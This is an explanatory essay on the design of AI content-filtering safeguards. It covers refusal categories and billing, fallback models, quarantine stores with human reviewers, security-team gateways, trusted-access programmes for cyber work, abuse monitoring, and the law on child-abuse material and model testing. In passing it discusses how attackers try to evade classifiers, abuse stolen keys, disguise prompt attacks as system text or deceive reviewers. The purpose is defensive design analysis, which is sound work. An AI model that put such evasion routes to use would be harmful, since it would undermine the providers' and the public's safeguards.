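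Saying nothing is also a poor option. *FORK* (2026) develops defences against attackers who read every refusal. The instructions for its guardrail include the line "Rejecting broadly is not a successful defense" and aim to limit what refusals disclose while still letting honest users recover after a rejection.

Outsiders can measure a filter's mistakes even if they never see what it withheld. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared 47 set-ups for content moderation, some of which used general-purpose models as detectors. When Anthropic's classifiers stopped a reply, the researchers received an empty response marked `refusal`. They knew which prompts were harmless, so they could count any refusal of those prompts as a false alarm. They had to leave out refusals that a model wrote in ordinary prose, because they couldn't get a definite verdict from them.

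### How Anthropic reports a refusal

In Anthropic's published example of its response format, a classifier has refused a request before the model produced any output. The `content` field is an empty list, the stop reason is `refusal`, and the usage record shows 412 input tokens and no output tokens. The response also includes a category and a one-sentence explanation.

In this case the empty field costs the developer nothing, because there was no answer to withhold. (A refusal partway through a stream is different, since the caller already has some of the text.) There are five categories, and Anthropic charges for early refusals in three of them:

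| Category | What the request might do | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware or other attacks on computers | No |
| `bio` | Help someone cause biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help develop a competing AI model | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Get the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Break another part of Anthropic's usage policy | No |
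| None (`null`) | Not stated | No |

The category shows a developer where to look, but it doesn't identify the words that caused the problem. Anthropic warns that harmless work in security, the life sciences and machine learning can set off the classifiers. A `null` category gives a developer almost no guidance, and Anthropic says `null` is a normal, permanent value. Developers can show the explanation to users, but their programs shouldn't depend on its wording, which can change.

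Refusals are also easy to overlook because Anthropic sends them as successful responses, so monitoring software that counts errors will miss them. A developer might first learn about false alarms from annoyed customers. Anthropic recommends recording each refusal as a separate type of event.

### Charging for refusals

Anthropic charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, these are refusals in categories where it measured few false alarms. It charges the normal price of the request. Every refusal, charged or not, counts towards the customer's rate limit.

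Charging this way costs heavy users much more than occasional ones. At 412 tokens a request, someone who sends 10,000 refused `bio` requests pays for 4.12 million tokens. A biology teacher whose application gets one false alarm a day pays for about 150,000 tokens a year. A false alarm costs more when the request is long. If a classifier wrongly refuses a question about a 100,000-token set of research papers, the developer pays for the whole request and gets no answer.

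The charge does little to deter someone with a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill. The rate limit slows the thief down, but the thief's requests also use up the owner's allowance. Two of the three charged categories mainly protect Anthropic from competitors, so some honest developers will pay for false alarms from a filter that has little to do with public safety.

Developers commonly ask for answers in a fixed format, and one might innocently include a field named `reasoning`. Anthropic can refuse that request under the `reasoning_extraction` category and charge for it. Because the category is specific, the developer can find the field and ask for a short explanation of the answer instead. If they had received only "refused", they might have kept paying for retries.

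### Sending the request to another model

When developers have Anthropic pass a refused request to another Claude model, they can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose one based on the category. The substitute may also refuse. Anthropic recommends no substitute for some categories, including `reasoning_extraction`, so the refusal stands if developers have left the choice to Anthropic.

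Having another model answer is probably the most useful part of the design for an honest developer who gets a false alarm. The user gets an answer, and nobody has to release the refused output. The response includes the name of the model that answered and the category of the original refusal, so the developer can still count false alarms.

But the substitute may be less capable. The user also waits for the refused attempt to finish before the new answer begins, and in the charged categories the developer pays for both attempts. If the substitute is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal with the name of a model to try later.

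If the developer has left the feature on, Anthropic sends later messages in a conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour after a switch, storing a fingerprint of the conversation instead of the text. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably refuse again. But a user who asked for the stronger model may spend that hour talking to a weaker one because the classifier was wrong about a single sentence.

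## Keeping flagged output under separate control

Returning only a verdict works well when nobody needs to see what the filter blocked. If someone may need to check whether the detector made a mistake, or the law requires the provider to preserve the material, the provider can quarantine flagged output in a separate store from which only authorised people can release it. The application then receives a reference to the stored item instead of the item.

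### How a quarantine works

A hosted image service with a quarantine could handle a flagged picture like this:

1. The service saves the picture in a store that the application's key can't open, and sets a date for deleting it.
2. It sends the application a category, the deletion date and a random reference.
3. If the developer thinks the detector was wrong, they send the provider the reference and an explanation.
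4. A reviewer logs in with their own account, enters a reason for looking, and opens the picture.
5. The reviewer releases the picture or upholds the block. The service logs the reviewer's name, the time, the reason and the decision, but not the picture.
6. On the deletion date, the service deletes the picture, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

The reference has to be independent of the picture. If the service used a hash of the file, anyone with a copy of a picture could work out whether the service had blocked it. A sequential number such as 10,482 would reveal how many outputs the service had flagged, and a caller could easily guess other valid numbers.

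A random 128-bit reference avoids both problems. If the store holds *n* items and someone tries *g* references, the chance of finding a valid one is at most *gn*/2¹²⁸. With a million items and a billion guesses a second for a year, the chance is at most about 1 in 10¹⁶.

The service still has to check who is using a reference, as it must with an identifier for stored reasoning, because references end up in logs and support emails. By contrast, anyone with access to the invocation log AWS offers can read blocked content without giving a reason.

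### Quarantined email

Office email systems already work this way. Microsoft's email system holds messages that its filters flag as dangerous or unwanted, and Microsoft's *Manage quarantined messages and files as an admin* explains that an organisation's administrators can view, release or delete any of them. Microsoft also has roles that let people read every quarantined message but not manage any. Guest administrators from other organisations can't manage quarantined messages.

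Recipients' options depend on why the filter held the message. According to Microsoft, recipients can by default view, release and delete messages held as spam or ordinary phishing, but not those held as "high confidence phishing". An administrator can relax the rules, but for malware and high-confidence phishing, recipients can still only request a release, which someone else has to approve.

Microsoft's *Quarantined messages FAQ* explains that the system records why it held each message and that administrators can find out who deleted one. The reason also affects how long a message stays in quarantine before it expires. If an administrator assigns a stricter policy, messages already in quarantine keep the looser rules until they expire. In a notice about changes planned for early 2026, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that they would have to release a message separately for each recipient.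 An AI service could likewise release a picture to one account without releasing it to every account that holds the reference.

The recipient of a phishing message usually didn't ask for it and is its likely victim, whereas someone who asks an AI for a forbidden picture may want it very much, and the victim may be a third party. The rule for high-confidence phishing is therefore a better model for AI output than the rule for spam.

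### A disputed medical picture

Suppose a company uses a hosted image model to make teaching pictures for nurses. A nurse asks for an illustration of intertrigo, a rash in skin folds, beneath an adult patient's breast. The provider's detector flags the picture as sexual. Trying again may not help, because the detector could flag every accurate picture of this rash.

The application notifies the nurse that the picture needs a check. The company's medical editor, who can see the nurse's prompt but not the picture, logs in to the provider's dispute page and explains what the picture is for. A reviewer at the provider opens the picture, compares it with the prompt and the editor's explanation, and sees that it is an ordinary clinical drawing. The reviewer releases it to the company's account, and the application retrieves it with the reference.

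| Stage | What the application sees | What the reviewer sees | What the provider's records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The category "sexual", a reference and a deletion date | Nothing | The account, category and time, with the picture in the separate store |
| Review | "Under review" | The picture, the prompt and the editor's explanation | The reviewer's name, the time and the reason for opening the picture |
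| Release | The picture | Confirmation of the release | The decision, and when the application collected the picture |
| Correction | Fewer blocks on similar requests, if the provider changes the threshold | Nothing further | A false alarm, and the deletion of the quarantined copy |

If the reviewer had upheld the block, the application would have received that decision and no picture.

One false alarm is a poor reason to loosen the detector for everyone. But if reviewers overturned 40 of the company's 50 disputed blocks, the provider would have good reason to raise the threshold for that account. That wouldn't mean the detector is wrong 80% of the time, because the company disputes only the blocks it thinks are wrong.

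A thief with the application's key would receive references but couldn't open the store or file a dispute, as long as both require a separate login. The thief could collect the rash picture after its release, but that would do little harm because a reviewer had already judged it acceptable. A stolen reviewer's login is much more dangerous because it opens everything in the store. The provider could limit how many items a reviewer can open in an hour and require a second person's approval for the worst categories.

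### Gateways run by a security team

A large firm can also divide control internally by having its security team run a gateway like those described earlier. The gateway holds the provider's key, and application developers get keys that work only on the gateway. The security team decides which checks to apply, based on the firm's own policy.

The settings determine how firmly this binds developers. LiteLLM's gateway has a mode in which the team lists its Bedrock checks in the gateway's own configuration. In this mode, the gateway ignores any guardrail settings in a developer's request. It treats all input as coming from a user, so nobody can avoid the check for prompt attacks by labelling text as a system instruction. By default, it also rejects attachments it can't scan.

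The gateway can also cover some of the gaps described earlier. It withholds a streamed answer until the whole answer has been scanned, although the team can instead let the text through and scan it at the end, which LiteLLM calls "detect-and-log, not prevention". When LiteLLM runs a guardrail the firm created in AWS, the team can also have that guardrail scan the arguments a model writes for outside tools. If the guardrail would mask part of an argument, the gateway blocks the whole tool call, because the tool might not be able to read the altered text.

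The firm has to keep the provider's key off developers' machines, because a thief could use it to reach the model directly and bypass the team's checks. Those checks still apply to anyone who steals a developer's gateway key. The gateway also doesn't protect the provider or the public from a malicious firm, since the firm's own staff can change the settings.

### Reduced filtering for approved customers

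Providers can also decide in advance which customers should get less filtering. They base that decision on evidence about the customer and their plans, whereas a quarantine reviewer looks at a particular output.

Azure's approval rule for "Annotate only" is one example, and Microsoft also requires approval to turn filters partly or fully off. In a January 2025 thread on a Microsoft forum, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) asked for help after Microsoft rejected an application to remove the filters completely. The customer said the filters were too strict. That may be true, but any customer who gets false alarms could say the same, so Microsoft learns little from the complaint about whether this customer can be trusted without a filter.

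The AI laboratories have built similar programmes for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely before granting access through its Daybreak programme. Earlier in 2026, it told approved customers not to extend their access to their own customers or use it in customer-facing products. A security firm could therefore use the access for its own research but not to power a public chatbot.

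Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic gives qualifying security professionals classifiers that block less. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reports that Anthropic reviews the applications itself and still blocks prohibited uses for everyone in the programme. Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and warns that it may still block approved customers' legitimate work.

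An approved customer's login is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply go back to standard access. Individual members also have to prove their identity with a government document.

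A passkey protects a person's login, but it would not by itself stop someone who had copied an API key from a program. On OpenAI's API, requests to GPT-6.1 Terra get the standard safeguards unless they include a field selecting reduced ones. This should prevent accidental use of the reduced safeguards, but a thief with a key to an approved project could presumably add the field too, so it helps if few keys have that access. Anthropic lets administrators of enterprise accounts assign such access by role, and on the API by workspace, so a firm could give it to its malware lab but not its support bot. On Team plans, the access applies to every user.

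### Retention for abuse monitoring

Providers can keep a record of flagged requests and answers to find abusive customers, but they look for abuse afterwards, so this doesn't withhold any output. According to Microsoft's *azure open ai content filtering*, Azure's monitoring uses automatic classifiers to label harmful prompts and answers, and other programs to look for patterns in how often a customer's content is harmful and how severe it is. Microsoft's staff can then review samples. A sudden run of harmful requests from a quiet account may also be the first sign that someone has stolen its key.

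Some customers don't want anyone at the provider to read their data. Microsoft lets customers who meet its conditions apply to change the monitoring, but warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. Changing the filters requires a separate approval, so a customer who wants both changes has to apply twice.

Organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement aren't currently eligible for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, according to its application form, *Cyber Use Case*. This is probably because Anthropic wants to be able to check what customers do with the extra freedom the programme gives them. A hospital's security team might therefore have to choose between keeping its data private and getting help with malware.

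### Why the law forbids returning some material

US federal law limits the provider's choice for child sexual abuse material ("child pornography" in the statutes) by making it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute it. Under the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, a first conviction for receiving or distributing it carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the child was under 12. The FBI warns that federal law also covers realistic computer-generated images.

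The statute allows a defence if nobody used a real child to produce the picture. It doesn't cover a picture made or altered to show an identifiable child, and a defendant has to raise it before trial. A developer would be unwise to store flagged pictures in the hope of using this defence.

Another defence covers people who come across the material by accident, but only if they are charged with possession and had fewer than three images. They must promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them in the meantime. Suppose an application saves every flagged picture from an image library, and its developer later finds three such images in the folder. The developer may not have committed a crime before finding them, because the offence requires knowledge, but can't use this defence afterwards.

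If a detector labels a picture as child sexual abuse and the service still sends it to the caller, the provider, too, may find it hard to argue that it distributed the picture unknowingly. A detector can be wrong, and a score isn't the same as a person knowing what the picture shows, but returning the picture creates this risk for no good reason.

#### Reporting and preserving it in the United States

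Online communication and remote computing services must also report apparent offences to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit that runs the national tip line. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a report as soon as reasonably possible once a service has actual knowledge of the facts, but it doesn't require services to look for such material. A service with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for a later one. For smaller services, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000.

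After a report, the service must preserve the report's contents for a year. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days. The service must keep the material in a secure place, follow the government's cybersecurity framework and limit staff access to what preservation requires. It may disclose the reported pictures only to NCMEC or law enforcement, or where legal process requires it.

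In effect, the law requires the provider to quarantine reported pictures and not release them to the developer. A provider that deletes its other flagged pictures after 30 days would need a separate store for the reported ones.

The 2024 law also sets stricter rules for companies that store such pictures for NCMEC. They must minimise the number of employees with access, use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, and have an independent security audit every year. An AI provider could reasonably adopt the same standard for its own store. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* gives services that report and preserve material as required some protection from lawsuits and prosecution, with exceptions for misconduct. In May 2026, a Senate amendment recorded in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) proposed limiting the liability of companies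 that store the material for the police.

A hash also refers to a picture without containing it. Under the U.S. Code, NCMEC can send services the hashes of known images but not the images themselves. Unlike a quarantine reference, a hash must be computed from the picture so that a service can recognise other copies. It is therefore of little use against a new picture that a model has just made.

#### Testing models in Britain and the United States

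These laws make it risky to test whether a model can produce such material, since a successful test could be a crime. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), the UK government acknowledged that testers could face prosecution for images they created, and promised to authorise testers only under rigorous conditions.

The resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets a government minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, which can cover offences including those involving indecent images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, allow the minister to withdraw an authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

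That power came into force on 29 June 2026. Testers need both the regulations and an authorisation to be protected, so a company that began testing under the Act alone would still be at risk.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government's published text lists that offence as not yet in force. Another part of the Act lets ministers extend the duties in Britain's Online Safety Act, including a duty to report this kind of material, to AI services. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

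The US has no equivalent federal protection for testers, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to create a safe harbour for companies that work in good faith to prevent such material. The Tech Coalition says there are important legal and ethical limits on what testers can generate. Without a safe harbour, they can't simply ask a provider to return everything its filter blocked to see how well the filter worked.

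### The costs of keeping it

A quarantine collects a provider's worst output in one place, along with the prompts that produced it, so it is an attractive target. Keeping less reduces the damage from a break-in. A service that flags 10,000 pictures a day holds 300,000 if it keeps each for 30 days, but only 70,000 if it keeps each for a week. The provider could also encrypt each picture with a separate key. Returning flagged pictures to thousands of developers instead spreads the same material over thousands of computers, many of them less secure, though no single break-in would expose everything.

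Keeping flagged output conflicts with promises to delete customers' data. A flagged medical picture may be based on a real patient's photograph, and a hospital may not want the provider to keep it or show it to a reviewer. The provider could store the quarantined output in the customer's own account, controlled by a separate team at the hospital. That would satisfy the promise, but it wouldn't stop a customer who wanted the forbidden output from getting it.

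Reviewing is also slow and expensive. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each of the 10,000 pictures, the work takes 83 hours a day, which requires eleven people working eight hours each. If the provider reviews only disputed pictures and developers dispute 2% of them, the work takes less than two hours a day. The nurse might still wait until the next morning, and an application that needs an answer within seconds can't rely on a quarantine to provide it.

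Reviewers may also suffer harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said that viewing violent and sexual material at work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't show how common such harm is, and those moderators saw far more of this material than someone handling a few medical disputes would. Still, a provider could limit its staff's exposure by reviewing only disputed pictures, showing each one small and blurred at first, and sending suspected child abuse images to a specially trained team.

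Someone who runs the model on their own machine can bypass a quarantine, just as they can any other local filter. A firm that runs an open model for its staff can still use a quarantine if the staff don't control the server.

### The alternatives against the four threats

The table covers only output that the detector has flagged.

| Arrangement | End user who sees it by accident | Malicious end user | Careless developer | Malicious caller, including a thief with a key |
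|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, from a hosted service | Protected | Gets nothing | Has nothing to leak | Gets only the verdict |
| Encrypted block | Protected | Gets nothing readable | Can leak a block that only the provider can decrypt | Depends on when the provider agrees to decrypt it |
| Quarantine run by the provider | Protected | Gets nothing unless a reviewer releases it | Can leak only a reference | Gets only a reference, unless they deceive a reviewer or steal a reviewer's login |
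| Gateway run by a firm's security team | Protected if the team blocks and buffers | Same | Can't weaken checks that the team has fixed | Stops a thief with a gateway key, but not one with the provider's key or a dishonest firm |
| Reduced filtering for approved customers | Depends on the customer's own safeguards | Same | Has more harmful output to leak | Screens applicants, but a stolen key may give access to more |
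| Retention for abuse monitoring | No direct protection | May help the provider notice repeated attempts | No direct protection | Still gets the output, but may lose the account |
| Quarantine in a local program | Protected while the developer keeps it on | Protected if the program runs on the developer's server | Protected from most accidents | No protection |
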